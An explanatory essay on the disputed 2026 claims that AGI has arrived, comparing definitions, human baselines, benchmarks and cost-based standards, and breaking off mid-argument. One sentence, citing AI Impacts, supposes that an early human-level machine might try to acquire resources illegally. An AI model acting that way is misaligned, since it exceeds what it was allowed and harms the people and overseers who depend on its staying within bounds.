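# When machines surpass humans: what counts as a human and what counts as a computer

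## What a claim that machines surpass humans leaves unsaid

In September 2026, two leading figures in the computer industry announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers who looked at the same evidence in the same weeks reached quite different verdicts. They disagreed partly about what the technology can do, but much of the disagreement arose because "machines have caught up with humans" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which humans, which machines, which tasks, and at what price.

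OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended his press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) also quotes him as saying "I think we're there", while leaving readers to decide for themselves. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry thing" that people define in their own ways. He said OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a point in time that everyone would recognise, but that this had not happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports him as saying that AGI had come in bits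 and pieces.

Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without hedging. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, and he congratulated OpenAI. Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips for Astra's training and had invested $30 billion in the company in February, so Huang was hardly a neutral judge, though *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) remarks that this does not make the claim false. When Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI was already here, Fridman had offered him a measure, which Fortune (2026) called very unusual: could an AI start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion? Oddly, Huang did not mention that measure in September, an omission that *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed out.

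The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, replied on 10 September in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It observed that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. The Next Web more generously took Brockman to be using one of OpenAI's own definitions, "systems that are generally smarter than humans". That may be right, but the definition leaves open the questions that Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised with Information Age: "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asked under what conditions and with which tools.

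Others disagreed with Brockman and with one another. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The consultancy Forrester titled its assessment *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came years earlier, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text). 程 (2026) reports in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that in October Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years in the future. The proposed dates for AGI therefore ranged from 2023 or earlier to about 2029.

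### Breadth, level and baseline

The phrase "as intelligent as a human" is confusing partly because it combines two measurements. Agüera y Arcas separates breadth, the range of tasks a system can attempt, from level, how well it does them. AGI is a claim about both, but they can vary independently. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but can do almost nothing else. People could ask the first large language models to do almost anything, though the models could barely put a sentence together.

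A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Ben Goertzel, who helped keep the idea of AGI alive when it was out of fashion, always expected machines to pass through the human level on the way to superintelligence, and calls that level "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. If he is right, some of those who deny that AGI is here don't contradict some of those who affirm it, because they are using the term differently.

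A singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes faster than people can follow or control. Because the word describes a pace of change in the world, the evidence for it would look different from a test score. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks for signs in interest rates because he reasons that a large jump in expected growth would raise them by a similar amount. He told Roytburg that Astra had raised interest rates only slightly, and that he expected the next five years to resemble a faster and harder dot-com boom, not yet a singularity.

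Comparing a machine with people requires measuring the people too, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The measured human performance that researchers compare with the machine's score is called the human baseline. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that OpenAI cited when it launched Astra, has a precisely described baseline. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games, and that the organisers did not select them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than that on 96% of levels.

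"Human" here means a typical member of the public who finished, which excludes everyone who gave up. That standard is reasonable but very particular. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a full score would not prove AGI, and it later declined to call Astra AGI. By November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so the test no longer distinguishes much between the leading models.

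### Five choices

Anyone who says that machines have surpassed humans has made five choices, whether or not they mention them.

The first thing such a claim leaves unsaid is which human it means. Walsh had an eight-year-old in mind. Roytburg cites a common definition on which AGI matches "a well-educated adult". Hassabis's standard is Einstein. He proposes giving an AI only the scientific knowledge that people had before 1901 and seeing whether it can derive, unprompted, what Einstein published in 1905. People also switch between standards without noticing. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks that Roytburg presents as a way to make the well-educated adult standard concrete. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do, and laughing at the right moments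 in a film, which nearly all of them can.

A claim that machines surpass humans can also leave unclear which machine it means. Within days of the AGI announcements, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced the proposed proof, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society rightly pointed out that Astra can't necessarily do what several systems can do together. Even naming Astra is not specific enough, because its ARC-AGI-3 score was 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it information and stores its notes.

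The tasks are harder to define than the human or the computer. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that works autonomously and outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the phrase leaves out care, responsibility and ethical judgement. Wages also respond to machines. If a machine does a job for almost nothing, the job may stop being economically valuable, so the list of tasks changes because of the systems it was meant to measure. ARC Prize defines AGI without reference to the market, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), Elon Musk predicted in the days before Astra's launch that by the end of 2027 AI would do all digital work, meaning every task that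 does not require changing the physical world by hand.

The share of tasks a machine must manage often depends on a single word. OpenAI's charter uses "most", while Forlini, describing OpenAI's definition from memory or from another version, uses "all". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios (2026) that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", and "many" commits him to very little. According to TechSpot, Huang had said on an earnings call in the summer that AGI was already here for certain tasks, but under most definitions, success at only certain tasks does not qualify as AGI. Marcus and Brundage are unusual in giving a number. They would count success on at least eight of their ten tasks as strong evidence of generality.

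People who claim that a machine surpasses humans most often leave out whether they are counting the time and effort a task takes. Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The machine did the task if only the finished result counts, but if Halperin's time counts too, he might as well have done it by hand. Goertzel says that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, but does it faster. Anyone who counts time will say that Astra surpasses him, while anyone looking for abilities he lacks will not.

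Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and under their contract the arrival of AGI would change what technology Microsoft could use and how the two companies shared revenue. They therefore needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived. An agreement of October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to confirm any declaration by OpenAI. According to 虎嗅网, the companies replaced this arrangement with fixed dates in April 2026, so that revenue sharing runs until 2030 and Microsoft's licence until 2032, regardless of any judgment about AGI.

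### The crossing date

The five choices together define the crossing date, which is the earliest time at which a machine *M* does at least as well as a human standard *H* on at least a fraction *f* of the tasks in a list *T*, at a cost no higher than *c*. *M* can be a single fixed model or a product line, such as whatever OpenAI currently sells. A product line improves over the years, so it can cross later. A fixed model that hasn't crossed when it is released can do so only if falling prices bring its cost down to *c*.

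The crossing date is the first date by which *M* has matched *H* on at least *k* of the *n* tasks within the cost limit, where *k* is *f* × *n* rounded up to a whole number. This assumes that once a machine has matched people at a task, it does not later fall behind. If *M* never reaches *k* tasks, there is no crossing date.

It follows from the definition alone that three changes can only delay the crossing date or leave it where it was. The first is raising the human standard on every task. Any performance that meets the new standard also meets the old one, so at any given moment the machine has matched people on the same tasks as before or on fewer. The second is a larger *f*, which means counting further down the same list of dates. The third is a tighter cost limit, which can disqualify performances but never admit new ones.

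Widening the choice of machine has the opposite effect. If *M* may be any machine from a pool that includes the original system, everything that counted before still counts, so the date can get earlier but not later. How much earlier depends on whether a single machine must handle the whole share of tasks. If each task may instead go to whichever machine does it best, a collection of narrow programs could surpass people on a long list of tasks even though none of them is general.

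These rules hold only if "higher standard" means higher on every task. A Nobel laureate in physics, for example, is not a higher standard than the median adult if the list includes plastering a wall. Adding tasks to the list, by contrast, can move the date in either direction, unless *f* is 1, in which case it can only delay the date or leave it unchanged.

### An example with invented numbers

This example assumes that there are only three tasks, that cost is no obstacle, and that one line of machines reaches human performance on them in the years below. The years are made up and are not predictions.

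| Task | Machine matches the median adult | Machine matches the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 2024 |
| B | 2024 | 2030 |
| C | 2032 | 2045 |

Take "most" to mean more than half, which with three tasks means two of them. The table then gives four crossing dates:

| Claim | Crossing date |
|---|---|
| Most tasks, median adult | 2024 |
| Most tasks, best expert | 2030 |
| All tasks, median adult | 2032 |
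| All tasks, best expert | 2045 |

Suppose four people in this imaginary world meet in 2026, each holding a different one of these standards and all accepting every number in the first table. One says that machines passed humans two years ago, while the others expect to wait four, six and nineteen years. No experiment would resolve their disagreement, because they agree on all the facts. The order of the two middle rows depends on the particular numbers in the example. Going from "most, best expert" to "all, median adult" requires the machine to match humans on more tasks but lowers the level it must reach on each. If the machine had needed until 2035 to match the best expert on task B, those rows would have changed places.

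The remaining choices also change the dates. Adding two easy tasks on which the machine matched the median adult in 2020 moves "most tasks, median adult" from 2024 to 2020. Adding two hard tasks on which it will not do so until 2040 moves the date to 2032 instead, though the machine is the same in both cases. If the machine's work on task B costs ten times a person's wage until 2027, requiring it to cost no more than a person moves "most tasks, median adult" to 2027. If in 2028 a specialised machine matches the median adult on task C only, then a mixture of machines matches the median adult on all three tasks by 2028, but no single system does so until 2032.

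The definition covers claims about performance, but some objections to AGI are about other things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet to learn, or use vast computing power on the simplest query. The computing power could be included in *c*, but his complaint about learning would stand even if today's models did every task on the list well and with little computing power. Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name. If the list of tasks really is open-ended, every benchmark is a sample from it, and someone has to argue that the sample is fair.

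People who have tried to say when machines will surpass humans have mostly made these choices in one of a few ways. Some set a human standard and measure machines against it. Others compare the work that machines and people do and what it costs. Some expect people and computers to merge, which would leave no separate human to compare with, and others deny that there is a single moment when machines surpass humans.

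## Judging machines against a chosen human standard

People who measure machines against a chosen human standard see the comparison as an ordinary measurement, like horsepower. James Watt rated steam engines by picking a figure for the work one horse could do in a minute, without first settling how strong horses are in general. Anyone could then work out how many horses an engine was worth. Real horses vary, and some can briefly exceed one horsepower, but an engine's power is still a matter of fact. "Human-level" could work the same way. A researcher chooses the people, gives them and the machine the same tasks, and compares the scores. Someone who chooses different people will get a different answer, but evidence can show whether each answer is true or false.

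This approach also avoids some questions that nobody knows how to answer. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. Under such a definition, a machine could qualify as AGI without being conscious or thinking as people do.

### A person as seen by a judge

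In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing similarly replaced the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", now known as the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. In Turing's example, the judge asks for a sonnet, and Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) points out that ChatGPT can write one on demand.

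In Turing's game, the human standard is the impression a person makes on a judge. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, according to Erika Johnson, who writes for the university. A machine that was indistinguishable from a person would be taken for the human about 50% of the time. GPT-4.5's higher score suggests that the judges relied on cues that don't identify humans very well.

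Morris and colleagues complain that in practice the Turing test often shows how easy people are to fool. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, give the example of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting conversational tricks and the gullibility of inexpert judges. A stricter judge would have failed it, so the result depends on the judge as well as the machine. More recent standards compare performance on tasks instead of relying on a judge.

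### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and her co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, rate a system on its performance compared with people and on its generality, or breadth. They rate generality as either narrow or general. The levels of performance are as follows.

| Level | Threshold | Examples among narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-following program of 1971 |
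| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) |

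The word "skilled" makes these thresholds much harder to meet than they look. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Most adults can't translate Welsh, but reaching the 50th percentile at it means doing better than half of those who can.

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, though it may do better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. They therefore called those models "Emerging AGI" and said that no public system had reached Competent AGI.

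The levels help with some disagreements over AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's view that the large language models of 2023 were already AGI at the Emerging level. The definition in OpenAI's charter fits Exceptional AGI better. Someone who accepts the levels can agree that AGI arrived years ago in Agüera y Arcas's sense and still ask whether it has arrived in OpenAI's.

However, nobody can work out GPT-6 Astra's level from the paper alone, because it doesn't list the tasks. The paper describes the list as too complex for one group to draw up and calls for a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding. It also doesn't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, beyond a guess that the share would be very high but less than 100%. In terms of the crossing date, the paper specifies *H* carefully but leaves *T* and *f* open. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026),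 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) objects to the other scale because it divides generality into only narrow and general. It proposes five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

### A well-educated adult, in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its choice of tasks on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones. The paper uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

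| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

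Each ability's points are divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation. Many of the tasks it failed are easy for people, such as recalling the name of someone met the day before. That task tests long-term memory storage, where neither model scored any points.

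These scores appeared in October 2025 and reflect the state of the art at that time. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the scores do not reflect Astra. Hendrycks and colleagues thought then that a score of 100% within a year was unlikely.

The total score depends heavily on how the mind is divided into abilities. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, and GPT-5 earned only 8 of their 30 points, compared with 49 of the other 70. If another researcher merged those three into one and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5 would score about 65% with the same answers. If the total were instead the score on the weakest ability, GPT-5 would get zero. That rule has some support from Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a mind to an engine whose worst part limits its horsepower. They admit that the total could mislead, because a system with 90% overall and no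 long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

They also refuse to give a system credit for covering up a weakness. A model can seem to remember a project because its user has pasted all the project's documents into the conversation, or seem to recall a fact because it has looked it up. They call these workarounds "capability contortions", though an employer might not care whether a system relies on them.

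Seven months earlier, Hendrycks had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which says that AI's abilities are too uneven for there to be a clear point at which AGI is reached. It recommends watching for particular dangerous abilities instead, such as expert-level virology. The two positions are compatible if the 100% mark is a convention for tracking progress rather than a point at which the technology suddenly changes character. In that case, though, a government couldn't use the mark alone to decide when to worry.

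### A sample of real people

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring people directly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists ten cognitive faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

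Their procedure begins with tests of each faculty. The tests should be private, so that no model can have trained on the answers, and an independent party should check them. A large sample of people then takes the same tests as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma. For each faculty, the researchers work out what percentage of the people the machine outperforms. They report the ten percentiles separately and don't combine them into an overall score.

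The profile avoids the weighting problem, but Burnell and colleagues illustrated it only with hypothetical systems. They said that good tests were scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that they were working with academics to build more. The choice of faculties is also open to dispute. Speed makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, while Burnell's group would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. *Humanitas ex machina*, an unsigned essay, objects that the group's list omits creativity. The group had already argued that judging creative work is highly subjective and that its faculties cover some of the processes behind it, such as switching between ways of thinking.

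According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that beats the sample's median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the people. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median on all ten, so a machine that was average at everything would be more consistent than most of them. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The real share is larger, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in eleven.

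### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that scores of this kind measure the wrong thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. Two chess players of equal strength would score the same on a test of chess, but if one had played a thousand games and the other ten million, the first would have learned far more from each game. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. The human standard is an ordinary person meeting an unfamiliar puzzle.

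This is why ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to learn as efficiently as people do. A machine trained to the Expert level on every existing task would still not meet the definition if it needed thousands of times more practice than a person to learn a new one. Applying the definition strictly requires deciding how much of the machine's and the person's earlier learning counts as practice. A language model has been trained on a large part of the internet before it attempts its first puzzle, and an adult has had decades of schooling and everyday experience.

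Critics object that the puzzles may measure a talent for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. According to Aguilera Briones, defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a machine that fails them has a real weakness. That was a good answer while machines were failing. In 2025 the best competition entry scored 24% on the second version of the benchmark, but the leading models now come close to a full score on the third, and passing an easy test doesn't show that a machine has no other weaknesses.

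The four standards compare different things, as this summary shows.

| Standard | Human | What the comparison measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Adults who have the skill | Performance on most cognitive tasks | A percentile for each level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten abilities from psychology | 100% |
| Burnell and colleagues | A sample of adults with secondary education | Ten faculties | None; a profile of percentiles |
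| Chollet and ARC Prize | An ordinary person facing something new | Efficiency of learning | As efficient as a human, on any skill |

The analogy with horsepower weakens here because Watt measured a single quantity, so an engineer who chose another horse could have converted between the two units. There is no way to convert between a percentile of skilled adults and a rate of learning. Some psychologists doubt that intelligence is a single quantity even in people. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", since different problems call for different abilities, some of which conflict. Small children, for instance, learn quickly but plan badly. If she is right, each standard can still give a true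 answer about the abilities it covers, but we should not expect the answers to agree.

### The argument that no single person can do everything

Early in 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin and David Danks work on data science, and Leon Bergen is a linguist. They argue that individual people are the clearest examples of general intelligence we have, so any standard that individual people fail is not a standard for general intelligence. They add that critics often hold machines to such standards.

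Erika Johnson lists four things that the authors think general intelligence does not require. It need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes even in their own fields, or cover every cognitive task, since nobody can do them all. It also need not resemble a human mind or surpass one. The authors answer particular complaints about language models in the same way. The models invent facts, but people have false memories. The models also have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

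They sort the positive evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The second, expert tier requires winning gold medals at academic olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasoning competently about practical and creative matters. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and they did not require the third because hardly any people reach it.

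According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), researchers often find a task that people can do and a model can't, such as a scaled-up logic puzzle, and conclude that the model does not reason. This conclusion doesn't follow, because cognitive abilities come in degrees, and people have them to different degrees too.

The argument refutes anyone who demands that a machine do everything. It is a weaker defence of any particular machine, because it excuses each limitation by pointing to a different person. Hawking was intelligent with very little movement, and a patient with amnesia can be intelligent without forming new long-term memories. It doesn't follow that a system with both limitations, and several others, would be as generally intelligent as a person, since limitations that are harmless alone might be serious in combination. Chen and his co-authors can reply that their case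 also rests on what the models do well, and critics have to answer that part of it.

### Replies to the *Nature* article

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that the article had redefined AGI. The term originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of situations, including new ones, whereas benchmarks test narrow abilities under controlled conditions, and developers can train models for them. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the *Nature* article moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two were the same. A claim about human-level intelligence could still be true after the label was corrected, although a term's history does matter to its meaning.

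The most useful evidence Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a firm judgement, while the models answered confidently. The three researchers take this to show that the same output can come from very different processes. They also mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, though nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. But misplaced confidence is a behaviour that a test can look for, and Burnell and colleagues would do so under metacognition. The experiment is therefore a stronger argument against tests that check only final answers than against testing in general.

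Some of their other evidence is out of date. They wrote that AI had solved only isolated mathematical problems, by searching and recombining known techniques, and that some of these had remained open mainly because they were obscure. By September an OpenAI model had proved a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is well known. Their more general claim, that the models of early 2026 depended on people to set tasks and check results, is harder to settle with one achievement.

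Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We do not fully know how human minds work, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He says this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without supposing that they understand anything. But if neuroscientists completely explained how brains produce speech and reasoning, nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. Engineers also can't tell from the training method alone which problems the finished model can solve. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats dismissing models because of their mechanism as one mistake and taking broad competence as proof of agency or human-like understanding as the opposite one.

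In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that it is circular to treat a language model's thoughtful-looking language as evidence of thought, because engineers design the models to produce such language. This is a strong objection to the Turing test, but a much weaker one where something other than a reader's impression decides whether an answer is right. Salvaggio accepts, for example, that computer code either runs or doesn't. His remaining examples are consoling a lonely person and writing about police brutality, where he thinks what matters is who is speaking and what they have lived through, which performance scores were never meant to measure.

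### Standards that most people would fail

Some definitions of AGI set a standard that nearly everyone would fail. Hassabis's Einstein test, for example, excludes almost every physicist. Another definition requires a machine to do "anything that a human can do at a computer". Because people differ enormously in what they can do, that machine would have to play chess like a grandmaster, compose like a great composer and prove theorems like a leading mathematician. No one person has ever done all of this.

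Less extreme standards have the same effect. If the task list for Levels of AGI includes many specialised skills, such as Welsh, tax law and programming, no individual would count as Competent, because nobody has most of the skills on the list. Many adults would if the list contained everyday skills instead. Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't want a superhuman combination of everyone's knowledge, but they concede that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area they test, not just anyone with a college degree.

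Defenders of demanding standards can reply that a standard is meant to measure ability, not to decide who counts as human. Most people can't run a mile in four minutes, but a four-minute mile is still a good measure of running. There are also reasons to look beyond the median person. Scientific discoveries come from a small minority, and a machine that could design a dangerous virus would be alarming even if it couldn't fold clothes, a limitation *Superintelligence Strategy* notes in some systems. Untrained people can also be a misleadingly easy standard. Most adults have never practised chess, so a program could beat the median adult while playing badly. It is fairer to compare the program with people who have learned the game, as Morris and her co-authors do.

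These replies justify the standards but not every conclusion people draw from them. A machine that fails Hassabis's test falls short of Einstein, but it could still have general intelligence, since nearly all humans would fail too. Using "AGI" only for systems that meet a standard ordinary people could pass, and "superintelligence" for systems far beyond the best humans, can avoid this confusion. These definitions would still leave a wide gap between the two, and a machine in that gap might match leading experts in some fields and an average adult in the rest.

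### Choosing the human after the result

A more serious worry is that someone who already knows the scores can pick the human standard that gives the answer they want. Aguilera Briones, a researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is a reconstruction of an argument common between 2023 and 2025, not a quotation from a particular person.

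The claim's "well-educated adult" can set two very different standards. If the machine only has to beat this adult on a selection of tasks, the models of 2025 could pass, provided that everyone accepted the selection. If it has to match the adult across all ten of Hendrycks's abilities, GPT-5's failure at long-term memory storage would rule it out by itself. Both standards use the same person but differ in the list of tasks and the share that the machine must pass, so naming the human isn't enough to prevent a favourable choice of standard.

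Aguilera Briones proposes fixing the areas of ability before seeing how a system performs, and declaring any later change. A revision should apply only to future results, with a record that lets people interpret the old ones. Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote a definition, who gains from a positive verdict and who certifies it. An interest in the verdict is a reason for someone else to do the checking, though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

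The standards based on psychology and on efficient learning score well on these criteria, while the bare claim that machines outperform humans scores badly because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. The ratings deserve some caution because Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, invented the criteria and gave all the marks, and says that nobody has yet tested whether other raters would agree.

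Sceptics can also move the standard in the opposite direction. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's observation that people redefine real intelligence whenever machines gain abilities once thought uniquely human. Chess was treated as a sign of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which people suddenly gave it less weight.

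Changing the test is sometimes fair. People had valued chess partly because they assumed that a machine able to play it well would be able to do much else. Deep Blue showed that this was false, so it made sense to look for a better test. But it would be a mistake to revise the earlier result too. When ARC Prize found its first set of puzzles too vulnerable to sheer computing power, it published a harder version under a new number. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, but the old scores stand. Similarly, 1997 remains the year a machine first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match, whatever chess shows about intelligence.

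## Judging machines by the work they do and what it costs

An employer considering a machine wants to know whether it would do the job and how much it would cost, and doesn't need to know how it compares with Einstein or with a sample of adults who finished secondary school. Some researchers think this is also the right way to decide when machines have surpassed humans. On this view, a machine has caught up with a worker when someone who could have either would choose the machine.

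The best argument for this view is that many people who ask when machines will surpass humans want to know when they might lose their jobs, or when the economy might start growing much faster. A machine that did a lawyer's work perfectly for $10 billion a year would be a scientific triumph, but it would not affect jobs or growth. If the question is about the effect on work, the definition has to include price. Judging machines by their work also avoids having to decide how to weight memory against reasoning, because buyers already weigh the qualities of a piece of work when they decide what to pay for it.

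AI Impacts (2014), a research group in Berkeley that studies predictions about AI, accepts this argument only for some purposes. It thinks cost matters for questions about the labour market, very fast economic growth, or companies using AI to speed up AI research. But people might react strongly to even a single, very expensive human-level machine, and it might try to acquire resources illegally, so those concerns apply before the price falls.

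### Human level at human cost

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, argues in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that "at least human-level" is a better description than "human-level AI". A machine's skills improve at different rates, so by the time its weakest skill reaches the human level, many of the others will be far beyond it. The first "human-level" machine would therefore be superhuman in most respects.

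She also says that people use the phrase for two different machines. One does what human minds do, however much it costs, and the other does it for the price of a human. The first could plausibly arrive years before the second and should arguably cause much less economic excitement. People often imagine them arriving together because they have no separate words for them.

An example with invented numbers shows how long the delay could be. Suppose that an hour of a tax adviser's work costs $50, and that in 2027 a machine first does the same work equally well for $3,200. If the machine's cost halves every year, it reaches $50 in 2033, six years after the machine matched the adviser's quality. If the cost falls by a factor of four every year, it gets there in 2030. In general, if the machine costs *C* at first, the worker costs *w*, and the machine's cost falls by a factor of *r* each year,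 the delay in years is

log(*C* / *w*) / log(*r*).

Because the formula is logarithmic, the wait grows much more slowly than the machine's starting cost. If costs halve every year, a machine that starts out ten times as expensive takes only 3.3 years longer to match the same wage. The cost of the $10 billion machine lawyer would fall to a salary of $100,000 in under 17 years. The formula holds only if progress is steady and the wage stays constant, and neither is guaranteed.

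AI Impacts was reluctant to estimate the real delay. It observed that few computer applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests the delay would be short. But some cost far more, and an early human-level machine might also be much slower than a person.

### Better, cheaper, or both

A machine can replace a worker without being as good. Suppose a customer thinks a barber's haircut is worth $30 and pays $20 for it, while a machine's slightly worse haircut is worth $27 and costs $5. The customer gains $10 from the barber and $22 from the machine, and so will choose the machine. More generally, if *v* is what the work is worth to the buyer and *p* is its price, the buyer prefers the machine when

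*v*(machine) − *p*(machine) > *v*(human) − *p*(human).

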